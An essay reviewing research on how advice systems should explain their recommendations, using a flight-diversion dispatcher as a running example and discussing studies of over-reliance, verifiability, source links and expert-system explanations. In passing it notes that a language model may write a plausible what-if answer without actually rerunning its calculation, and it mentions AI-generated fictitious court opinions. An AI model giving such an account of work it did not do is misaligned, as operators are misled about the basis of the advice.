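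The researchers count the reduced need for checking among the benefits of transparency. It did save the pilots some work, since they had to go through menus to check each broadcast and chart. But the probability came from the same algorithm as the recommendation, so it was not an independent reason to believe it. If the planner had used a wrong runway length, both could have been wrong, and the pilots would have been less likely to look at the data that revealed the mistake.

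The experiment can't show whether the pilots would have caught such a mistake, because it never presented them with one. By the planner's own risk algorithm, no better option existed for any of the aircraft, so agreeing was always correct by that standard and every rejection counted against the pilot. The ten pilots who rejected at least one high-risk recommendation when they could see the reasons may have spotted real weaknesses in it, or they may merely have been put off by reading about crosswinds. The experiment's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

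Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to believe the planner's risk estimates but, for high-risk aircraft, doubted that it had found the best airport. The possible gain from finding a better airport may explain this. If an aircraft has a 95% chance of landing, a better airport can add at most five percentage points. At 55%, it could add up to 45, so even a slight doubt about the planner's search makes it worth checking other airports. The reasons did little to settle that doubt because, as the paper describes them, they concerned the recommended airport. A pilot who had learned why that airport had a 55% chance still didn't know that the next best had 48%. Showing the next-best airport and its probability might have saved more searching than the reasons did.

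### Operators who had to catch wrong plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave people some wrong advice in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles on missions, and for each mission a program recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. They completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of each eight, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander intended.

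The first display showed the basic plan. The second added reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third marked uncertain factors by making their wedges or vehicle icons transparent, and added text about the uncertainty, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount. Bhaskara's review gives the rates at which participants accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones, or the differences needed to calculate them. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from those rates, given five right and three wrong recommendations per display.

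| | Basic plan | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Plan A when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Accepted Plan A overall | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Chose correctly overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

The overall acceptance rate hardly changed, but correct choices rose from about two-thirds to six in seven. Agreement data alone, which is all the NASA team could collect, would not have shown this improvement.

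Reasons helped participants accept good plans and reject bad ones. Information about uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad ones. It didn't lead them to reject more good plans, so it hadn't just made them suspicious of everything. Participants probably had messages the program had not taken into account, and could tell from a statement about where its knowledge was weak which messages to compare with its plan. The dispatcher is in the same position when she knows about the parking stands.

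Mercado and colleagues found that workload and response time did not increase with the fuller displays. Participants trusted the program's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the basic one. The program was wrong three times in eight with every display, so better advice does not explain the higher trust. Trust may have risen because the fullest display made the program easier to use well.

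This experiment gives better evidence about over-reliance than the NASA study, but it has limits. An airline would probably soon stop using a planner that was wrong in three cases out of eight, and people who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert. The supporting information was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the experiment did not test how people respond to false reasons for a mistaken plan.

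The two studies together also cannot establish which level matters more. NASA added the prediction first and the reasons second, and the prediction changed how much pilots looked up. Mercado and colleagues added the reasons first and the uncertainty second, and the reasons produced most of the gain in accepting right plans. In both studies, the first addition may have had a larger effect because it came first. An experiment to compare the levels would need one display with only levels 1 and 2, another with only levels 1 and 3, and some wrong advice on each.

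Adding more information can also cancel the benefit of giving a reason. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which a program advised people on rerouting a convoy. People accepted wrong advice less often when the program gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, than when it gave none. When it also gave the age of the fog report, the improvement disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the age had created ambiguity, because people couldn't tell whether an hour-old report of fog was still worth acting on. The dispatcher's two-hour-old braking report could cause the same problem. "Braking report two hours old; rain since then" would show her what the age implies.

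The same experiment is evidence against choosing a display by asking operators which one they like. The participants who received only the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances, but they also trusted the program least and rated it the least usable.

### How to word uncertainty, and how much detail to give

Chen and colleagues reviewed research on displaying uncertainty and found it "anything but clear", but drew some general advice from it. People misread extreme probabilities. A rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, although it cuts the chance of failure to a fifth. Ranges and graphics may work better than a single number. In a study of automated air traffic control by Bass and colleagues, colours and symbols showing the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading helped more than a single probability, with or without the logic behind it. For fuel, Chen and colleagues describe a row of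 blocks with a red line at the refuelling limit. A similar bar could show the dispatcher at a glance how close a second attempt at Hanover would bring the flight to its reserve.

Their advice to present military outcomes as chances of success rather than failure is harder to accept. It rests on findings that people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. But an 85% chance of landing at the first attempt and a 15% chance of having to go around are the same fact. If the dispatcher would divert on reading one and wait on reading the other, a designer who shows only one makes part of the decision for her, and there is usually room to show both.

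Gönül and colleagues varied the length and tone of explanations in their forecasting experiment. Some of the 116 students read explanations of little more than a line, and others read four or five lines. Half of the explanations at each length used confident words such as "definitely", and half used cautious ones such as "possibly". In one example, a government subsidy "is certainly responsible" for a rise in a share price, while in the cautious version it "may have led to" the rise.

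The researchers expected long explanations and confident ones to be more persuasive, but found support for neither idea. Length and tone made no detectable difference to how students treated single-number forecasts. They did affect, in combination, how students treated forecasts given as a range.

| Share of forecast ranges that students changed | Cautious wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
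| Short explanation | 51% | 57% |
| Long explanation | 56% | 54% |

These differences are small. The analysis also treats 3,480 forecasts as separate observations although 116 students produced them, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. This evidence gives designers little reason to prefer one tone over another, so they can match the wording to how certain the advice is.

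The students' own opinions of an explanation predicted their behaviour much better. In one class, 47 students rated how informative each explanation was. They changed 27% of the single-number forecasts whose explanations they found helpful, and 55% of those whose explanations they found misleading. Gönül and colleagues conclude that designers should consider how informative an explanation is. But students may also have rated an explanation more highly because they already agreed with the forecast.

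The researchers had generated the share prices artificially and used a standard smoothing formula to produce the forecasts from past prices alone. There was no subsidy, and the formula could not have taken news of one into account. On average, the students still found the explanations somewhat helpful. An operator can therefore rate an explanation as informative even when it contains no information about the case or about how the system reached its advice.

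*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) studied how the amount of detail in an explanation affects clinicians' trust and reliance. The researchers wrote eight fictional cases of patients with balance problems and built a mock program that suggested a diagnosis for each. Four of the diagnoses were wrong. Four clinicians saw a fuller explanation, which listed the medical history, symptoms and examination results behind the diagnosis. Three saw only the examination results. One clinician finished only four cases, so there were 52 decisions.

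| | Fuller explanation | Thinner explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Rejected a right diagnosis | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Decided correctly overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| Clinicians whose trust rose | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

Bussone and colleagues interpret this as fuller explanations causing over-reliance and thinner ones causing under-reliance, which they call self-reliance. That may be right, but the study had only seven participants, so they sensibly ran no statistical tests. One clinician in each group accepted all eight diagnoses, and another in each group did well, accepting three right diagnoses and rejecting three wrong ones. The difference between the groups therefore comes from only three people.

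The clinicians' comments as they worked are more useful to a designer than the counts. Those with the shorter explanation assumed that the program had ignored the patient's history and symptoms, because the display did not mention them. They trusted it less because of this apparent omission, which the researchers had created by shortening the list. If a display leaves something out to save space, it should state that the system used it. Clinicians with the longer explanation sometimes gave up their own view, and one reasoned that the system must know more. Yet the longer list contained only what the clinician had just typed in, and another clinician said, "it just tells me what I know already."

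The program also gave a percentage of certainty, and remarks by four of the clinicians showed that they didn't understand it. One wondered whether 19% beside Menière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear, meant a 19% chance that the diagnosis was correct. The clinicians accepted 21 of 26 diagnoses with high percentages and 18 of 26 with low ones. But the researchers had made half of the diagnoses wrong at each level of certainty, so paying little attention to the percentage didn't make the clinicians' decisions any worse. The result is therefore weak evidence that such figures have little influence in general.

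When asked what would have helped, they said they wanted evidence against the diagnosis as well as for it, the medical link between a finding and the disease, and the other diagnoses the program had considered. NASA's pilots also looked for alternatives, in their case other airports.

### The order in which to choose

A designer can start by asking which decision is still open when the display appears. If storms have already closed Hamburg, showing reasons not to land there wastes the dispatcher's time. She may be choosing between Hanover and Bremen, or between diverting now and circling for ten minutes in case the weather clears. The display should compare the options she has, so if it shows a prediction for Hanover, it should show one for circling next to it.

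What the display shows should also depend on how much time she has. With thirty seconds, she can probably use only the proposal and its main consequences, so the reasons can stay hidden until she presses a key. With ten minutes, she can read the reasons and make a phone call, so the display should also identify which uncertainties a call could resolve. The designer should plan for the time she has on a bad night with several flights in trouble, since that is when she will rely on the planner most.

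Then the designer should find out what operators know that the system does not, for example by interviewing them. NASA's pilots said that in an emergency they care about distance and about whether an airport has services for their airline. Airline services are not among the main factors that Sadler and colleagues list for the planner. A pilot who rejected a recommendation because his airline had no staff at the airport might have been right, and he would have seen that his knowledge was needed if the designer had included a line saying that the planner ignores airline services.

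Finally, the designer should ask which predicted consequence would change the decision, and at what value. Setting a threshold for a stated probability is a separate problem, but even a rough threshold narrows the choice of what to show. If the dispatcher would divert to Hanover at either 80% or 95%, she doesn't need a more precise figure. If she would refuse any diversion that could leave less than 15 minutes of fuel, she needs to know how much would remain after a second attempt. She also needs to know about the storm cell if flying around it would take the flight below that limit. The display for the Hamburg flight might then read: "Divert to Hanover now. Lands with 30 minutes of fuel, or 20 after a second attempt. Circling for 10 minutes first leaves 20, or 10 after a second attempt. Braking report is two hours old, with rain since. Call the tower. Parking not checked."

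## Giving operators a way to check the advice

A dispatcher can only believe or doubt the line "Lands with 30 minutes of fuel", but "Call the tower" gives her a way to find something out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice, and that this is why a few explanations help people decide and most do not.

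Their standard for improvement is complementary performance, which means that operator and system together do better than either does alone. If a planner is right 95% of the time and a dispatcher 80%, a pair that reaches 90% has improved on the dispatcher, but the airline would do better to let the planner decide. Explanations can produce that kind of gain just by making people defer more often. To get above 95%, the dispatcher has to catch some of the planner's mistakes without rejecting much of its good advice, so she has to be able to tell the two apart.

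### What a drawn path proves

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Someone has to decide whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and a program answers "yes". With only that answer, she can take it on trust or ignore it and solve the maze herself. If the program also draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a route may mean exploring dozens of dead ends, but checking one only means following it. She can accept the good answers quickly and spend her effort on the mazes where the program failed. The drawn route can therefore help her even if the program is less accurate than she is.

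Many problems in computer science are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. One is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Every known method of finding such a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once. The finished colouring is called a certificate, and Fok and Weld think a useful explanation works like one.

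The drawn path can prove that the maze has a solution, but it can't prove that there is none. If the path crosses a wall, the maze may still have another path that works. The program's answer is then correct even though its path is wrong, and the person may reject it. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the maze from scratch. Likewise, if the planner recommends Hanover because of a weather report that turns out to be wrong, the dispatcher has lost a reason for choosing Hanover, but it may still be the best choice.

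A "no" answer needs a different certificate. In a maze, the program could shade every square reachable from the entrance. If walls enclose the shaded area and the exit lies outside it, no route exists. For the colouring problem, nobody knows a short proof of impossibility that works for every network. This matters because ordinary advice often implies a negative claim. "Hanover is the nearest open airport" implies that no nearer airport is open, and a photograph of Hanover's runway would not establish that.

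Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the program recommends the one with the shortest route from the start. Drawing the route to that exit proves that the route exists, but gives no information about the other two exits. They conjecture that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would. They tested neither claim, and the second needs a qualification. A person can compare the lengths of the three drawn routes, but the drawing doesn't prove that each is the shortest route to its exit. If the route to the recommended exit is 35 steps and the route drawn to another is 40, she still has to trust that the program didn't miss a 34-step route to that other exit. NASA's pilots had a similar doubt about whether the flight planner had found the best airport.

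### Did the results decide the labels?

To support the thesis, Fok and Weld compiled a table of 29 experimental tasks from 25 papers, marking whether the explanation in each task enabled verification and whether people and system achieved complementary performance. The explanation enabled verification in five tasks, including mazes, trivia questions and questions answered from Wikipedia, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did. In those three, people achieved complementary performance even when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

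Many of the 21 failures involved predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend or how much someone earned. The explanation usually listed the facts that had most influenced the program. Such a list may help someone find faults in the program, but it cannot show whether a particular defendant will reoffend.

The two columns match perfectly. That could mean the thesis is right, or that Fok and Weld's knowledge of the results influenced their labels. They describe no procedure for deciding whether an explanation enabled verification, and they do not report that anyone made the judgement without knowing the outcome. For example, teams led by Alicia Parrish and Samuel Bowman both had people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments, but Fok and Weld label only Bowman's task as enabling verification. The difference may be justified, since Bowman's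 participants could question the system and Parrish's could not, but a person who had not seen the results could easily have given both tasks the same label. The table also labels written arguments about logic puzzles as not enabling verification, though a patient reader can check a logical argument step by step.

Independent labels matter even more because the thesis becomes true by definition if "verify" covers anything that helps people tell right advice from wrong. Every explanation that improves decisions would then let people verify. But the thesis is false if "verify" means establishing the answer conclusively. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment with unmanned vehicles, participants rejected more wrong plans when the display marked what was uncertain, even though a note about fog did not prove any plan wrong. Fok and Weld avoid both extremes by treating verification as a matter of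 degree. They expect that drawing 90% of a maze route would still help, because it leaves little to solve. Researchers could test this version by giving people each task and its explanation, measuring how long they take to establish whether the advice is right, and only then looking at the results.

### Laughlin's four conditions

Psychologists who study groups had met a similar question before. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that a group working on mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate it to the rest. Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for such a demonstration in 1986, which Fok and Weld summarise:

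1. The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics.
2. There is enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
4. The member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

A Sudoku puzzle meets all the conditions. A flight diversion meets the first reasonably well, because the dispatcher and the planner both use minutes, miles and metres of runway, though they may have no agreed way to weigh a long delay for 180 passengers against a slightly higher risk on landing. The second condition often fails because nobody knows where the storm cell will be in half an hour, and no display can fix that.

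Whether the third condition holds depends on the operator. A dispatcher can follow a fuel calculation but probably can't judge the statistical model behind "85%". The fourth fails on a busy night, when she has no time to follow a demonstration, and she can't get answers to her objections from a fixed display as she would from a colleague. Sometimes she is the member with the right answer. For example, she knows that Hanover's parking stands are full, but most planners would give her no way to demonstrate it.

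An operator can therefore often verify parts of the advice but not the whole. She can check whether the runway is open and whether the fuel figures add up, but not whether Hanover will turn out to be the best choice. For the parts that operators can't verify, designers have tried other methods, such as critics and debates between systems.

### When a check is worth its cost

Even when a dispatcher can check the advice, doing so may lose more than it saves. Suppose the planner is right 90% of the time, accepting wrong advice means a loss of 100 units, and the dispatcher can always find the right answer unaided with effort equivalent to a loss of 20. If she accepts everything, she loses 100 units in one case out of ten, an average of 10 per case, which is already less than the 20 she would lose by solving every case herself.

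Suppose she has a perfect check that costs *c* per use. In the tenth of cases where the advice fails the check, solving the problem adds a cost of 20. Her average cost is *c* + 2, so the check is worth using if *c* is below 8. If the check catches only half of the errors, solving the cases it catches adds an average of 1, and the wrong advice it misses adds 5. Her average cost is then *c* + 6, and the check is worth using only if *c* is below 4. If it also raises a false alarm on a tenth of the right advice, the unnecessary work adds another 1.8, and the limit falls to 2.2.

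Without false alarms, the rule is that checking beats blind acceptance when

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *S*),

where *p* is the chance that the advice is right, *d* is the share of errors the check catches, *L* is the cost of accepting wrong advice and *S* is the cost of solving the problem unaided. Checking must also cost less than solving every case unaided, which matters when the advice is poor.

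Checking therefore becomes less worthwhile as the advice improves. At 99% accuracy, even a perfect check is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.8. An operator who stops checking a very reliable system may be acting reasonably, though she will miss its rare mistakes.

The system can reduce the average cost by showing which advice is doubtful. Suppose three-quarters of the recommendations have a 98% chance of being right and the rest have a 66% chance, so the overall rate is still 90%. With a perfect check costing 5, the dispatcher should accept the first group and check the second. Her average cost is then about 4.5, compared with 7 if she checks everything. NASA's pilots did something similar when they explored fewer alternatives for low-risk aircraft. But this only works if the stated probabilities are accurate.

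The dispatcher spends her own time on the check, while passengers and the airline bear much of the loss from a wrong diversion. If her share of the loss is only 30, a perfect check is worth her while only if the time it takes is valued at less than 1, rather than less than 8.

Fok and Weld's example of Avery and Blake shows how much people can gain from a perfect check that takes no effort. The two classify images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50%, and the program that advises them only 10%. Its explanations let them recognise every right answer, so they accept those and classify the other images themselves. Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

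The program has improved the accuracy of both, even though it is wrong nine times in ten. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that the program's successes are independent of theirs. Avery would stay at 80% if the program recognised only images she would have recognised anyway, and would reach 90% if it recognised only images she would have missed. The example also leaves out the effort of checking. With the dispatcher's costs and advice that is right 10% of the time, a perfect check is better than working unaided only if it costs less than 2.

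Both members of the pair accept right advice and reject wrong advice almost perfectly, yet their results differ by 27 percentage points. Fok and Weld use this difference to point out that recording when operators accept advice does not measure how well they do after rejecting it.

### Mazes that were easier or harder to check

The calculation assumes that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of error. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a highlighted path to it, which went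 through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The first experiment had 340 participants and used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. The highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes. In a small maze, tracing the path saves little effort, because people can find the exit almost as quickly themselves.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave another 170 people the path as a list of written directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same steps but took more work to trace. These participants over-relied more than those with the highlighted path, and no differently from those with no path. In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they over-relied less when the reward was 50 cents.

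| Comparison | Extra over-reliance in the first condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No path vs highlighted path, small maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No path vs highlighted path, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No path vs highlighted path, large maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Path in words vs highlighted path, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Path in words vs highlighted path, large maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
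| 1 cent vs 50 cents, large maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The estimates come from a statistical model and are not percentage points. The estimates for the path in words are better evidence for the verification thesis than Fok and Weld's table, because the researchers decided in advance which path would be easier to check and kept its content the same. The evidence that paths help more as mazes get harder is weaker, because the estimates rise with maze size but their intervals overlap a lot.

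In a third, exploratory experiment, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version each faced about three wrong suggestions, or some 45 in total, and never accepted one. But software that can turn the path blue has already found the mistake, so it could have withheld the suggestion. The result therefore supports letting a program do the checking where it can.

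The mazes also made checking unusually informative. An answer was always right if its path was unbroken and wrong if it was broken, so the one-sidedness that Fok and Weld describe never arose. Also, no one had to deal with a convincing explanation of a wrong answer, which a language model can easily write.

### Five kinds of check

A designer who has no path to draw can still offer other checks, such as a quoted source, which lets the operator confirm that a document contains a statement. That is enough for Fok and Weld's question about where Albert Einstein was born, if the document is trustworthy and the passage names Ulm. In their other example, a program classifies a film review as favourable and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The highlighted quotation is accurate, but one passage is not enough to establish the verdict of a whole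 review. To check the program's classification, the operator also needs to see the passages that count against it.

A source can also be outdated or nonexistent. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting fictitious court opinions that an AI system had generated.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how sources affect readers' accuracy. They asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, chosen because most people in a pilot study had got them wrong. An imaginary language model called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and relevant web pages, some with both and some with neither. The last row of the table below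 is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Answered correctly overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful check should. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. The benefit of sources was modest, though, given that people could have scored 50% by guessing. The links also led to mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of a language model's citations.

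The second kind of check is a calculation that the operator can redo. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways too. Printing "213 of 430 million, or 50%" would have let people check the claim without doing the division themselves.

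Redoing a calculation checks the arithmetic but not the inputs. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice the last square of a Go board would hold if the first square held one grain and each later square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. A participant accepted the answer at first and found the mistake only after looking at sources. Similarly, the dispatcher can confirm that 50 minutes of fuel minus 20 minutes of flying leaves 30, but this will not reveal a faulty fuel reading.

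With a what-if query, the operator changes an input and the system reruns its prediction. The dispatcher might ask what happens if braking at Hanover is poor, and see the chance of landing fall from 85% to 60%. She learns how much the advice depends on braking, and therefore whether the call to the tower is worth making. She can also find omissions: if she enters that all the parking stands are full and nothing changes, the planner's model leaves out parking. But a what-if query only tests how the model behaves. If the model has the wrong runway length, every rerun will have it too. The query also fails if the software does not rerun the prediction. A language model asked "What if braking is poor?" may write a plausible reply without doing so, and the dispatcher would learn nothing about the calculation behind the original advice.

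Machine-checked proof goes further than the others in one respect, because the operator does not have to follow the reasoning. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal argument follows from stated assumptions by stated rules. A planner could supply a proof that its diversion breaks none of the airline's rules on fuel, crew hours and runway length. It could also prove that no nearer airport in its database meets those rules. The operator still has to trust the checker and read the statement that was proved. If the rule for runway length assumes a dry surface, a proof that Hanover's runway is long enough is of little use in the rain. A proof also cannot establish that the database is current.

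Finally, the operator can compare answers from independent advisers. Suppose two planners choose between Hanover and Bremen, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 99% chance of being right. If half of each planner's errors come from a runway database that both use, that chance falls to 94%. When the planners disagree, the dispatcher knows that one is wrong but not which.

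Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) provide some evidence on this in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. Participants could consult anything else online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Those who consulted more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI summaries in search results, answered more accurately. Visits to ordinary websites made no detectable difference.

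Consulting other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was right, but had no clear association with accuracy when it was wrong. A second system therefore seems mostly to have reassured people about answers that were already correct. The researchers deliberately wrote questions on which conflicting web pages mislead chatbots and search engines, so different systems probably tended to make the same mistakes. This may also be why ordinary websites helped so little.

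### How often people check

These checks help only the operators who use them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, each of the 308 participants had source links on four questions, but 189 never opened one, and 45 opened at least one on all four. When people opened a source, they took about twice as long, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. Where Theta was wrong, they answered 37.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 24.2% when they didn't open a source, but they still agreed with the wrong answer 63% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because those who chose to click may have been more careful anyway.

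Yazan and colleagues found a similar division. Of their 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. People checked less if they trusted chatbots and more if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference. This is understandable, since people check because they do not know whether an answer is right, but it means they had no usable sign of which answers were wrong. Participants probably checked more than usual, because they had installed a tracker and each question came with a "Web Search" button.

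Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The users had shared these conversations publicly or agreed to their collection. In 28.7% of the exchanges, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. This figure doesn't measure how often people verified answers, because the records do not show whether anyone opened a link or searched elsewhere, and a user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the system that may have made the mistake.

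Users often had little to inspect. In the same exchanges, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. Both figures are rough, because a small audit suggested that about a third of the appeals to authority were false matches, and some of the released records had lost source links that users may have seen. But the false matches alone are far too few to explain the gap.

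An explanation may itself reduce checking. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), non-experts judged factual claims with the help of an AI system's verdicts and could easily open the underlying evidence. They used the evidence in every version of the experiment, but less often when the system also gave an explanation in ordinary prose. They returned to it when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. This is a sensible way to save effort if bad explanations usually look bad, but it doesn't protect people from a fluent explanation of a wrong answer, which is when the evidence would be most useful.

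Participants also tried to work out how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names. A designer can make reliability easier to judge by including the evidence, its origin and its age in the explanation. "Braking good, Hanover tower, 14:10" takes no longer to read than "braking conditions are favourable", and the dispatcher can see whom to call and whether the report is too old to use.

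## Finding out whether the reasoning shown produced the advice

The dispatcher can call the Hanover tower to find out whether braking there is good, but not whether braking affected the planner's choice. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the advice, and she can't judge it by checking facts about Hanover.

Early expert systems mostly avoided this problem because their rule traces came straight from the program's record of what it had done. But an accurate trace often didn't help the person reading it.

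### An accurate trace that physicians could not use

The Digitalis Advisor, a program written at MIT in the 1970s, recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The effective dose is close to the poisonous one, and some patients are unusually sensitive, so the program lowered the dose when it found a condition that increases sensitivity. It generated its explanations by translating its own code into English.

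Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) prints a program's account of how it handled a patient's myxedema, a thyroid disorder. According to the account, the program added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions", set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to the reasons for reduction. The program did take these steps, but most of them are record-keeping that a physician would never think about, and she has to guess from the 0.67 that the program is about to lower the dose.

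In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure. Others wanted a medical reason, such as why it recommended a temporary reduction. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. A few didn't understand the program's questions. One wondered whether "stable" kidney function included kidneys that worked badly but steadily. A translation of the code could answer only the questions about calculation, because the code did not contain the medical reasons.

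Programmers could have stored the reasons as English sentences beside the code. Swartout saw that this would make explanations unreliable, since someone could change the code without updating the sentences. The program would then display a description of something it no longer did.

### Keeping the knowledge behind the rules

Swartout had a computer write the advisory program from medical knowledge and record how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication.

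XPLAIN uses two stores of knowledge. The domain model holds facts about causes, such as that digitalis, low potassium and high calcium each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The domain principles hold general methods. One of them is to check for any finding that adds to a dangerous effect of a drug, and to reduce the dose if the finding is present. XPLAIN compares this principle with the model, finds that low potassium and high calcium both fit, writes a check for each, and saves the facts that fitted.

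When the finished program prompts for the patient's potassium level, the physician can type "why?". XPLAIN retrieves the saved facts and displays an explanation that the program is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that low potassium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect, and that the program will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. If she asks the same about calcium, the answer is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium.

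This domain justification is unusually closely tied to the program, because the causal fact in the explanation is the reason the check exists. If someone removed the link between calcium and the heart's rhythm from the model and ran XPLAIN again, it would generate neither the calcium check nor the explanation. The tie is looser for numbers, because the developer supplies those. XPLAIN can justify lowering the dose, but presumably not lowering it by 25% rather than 10%.

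Few developers took up the idea. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues discuss a later framework of Swartout's, which also required developers to set out general knowledge from which the computer would derive the rules. They suggest that developers found this burdensome because it seemed unnecessary for the system's main job. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) called XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thought they best suited the engineers who build such systems.

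### Building a separate line of explanation

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, treated explaining as a problem in its own right and argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the system's reasoning substantially and add information to it. According to Lacave and Diez, Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, leaves the expert system unchanged. The expert system passes on clues about its reasoning, a filter selects some of them, and a separate module uses its own knowledge of the field to build an explanation around them.

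Wick points out that human experts do something similar. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps from other knowledge, including textbooks. He suggests that if a system's method is too complicated for a user, the designer could explain the answer using a simpler one.

*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes a program that shows both the gain and the loss. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and a planning program chooses the sequence of cuts and the tool and speed for each. The planning program reduces the job to abstract features, finds an outline plan that suits those features, and fills in the details. The explanation tool, RIETO, uses none of these steps. It searches the stored knowledge, which engineers had gathered from textbooks, catalogues and experts, for a rule that supports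 the part of the finished plan being explained.

In the session that Kühn and Birk print, the user asks why the plan specifies a size 15 cutting insert. RIETO replies that a square insert of this size suits cuts with a medium chip section, the cross-section of the metal the tool shaves off. When the user asks for the source, RIETO cites a textbook. A trace of the planner's steps would have been much longer and harder to check against a book.

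But the machinist can't tell whether the chip section influenced the choice. Suppose the planner has a fault that makes it pick size 15 for every job. On a medium cut, RIETO would still give its reassuring answer, whereas a trace would have exposed the fault. On a heavy cut that needed another size, RIETO should find no rule in favour of 15, report that it could not justify the value, and list the rules that recommended something else. So the separate explanation can catch a wrong choice, but it hides a faulty method that happens to give a right one. The machinist would learn of the fault only when it produced a bad plan, and only if he asked about the insert.

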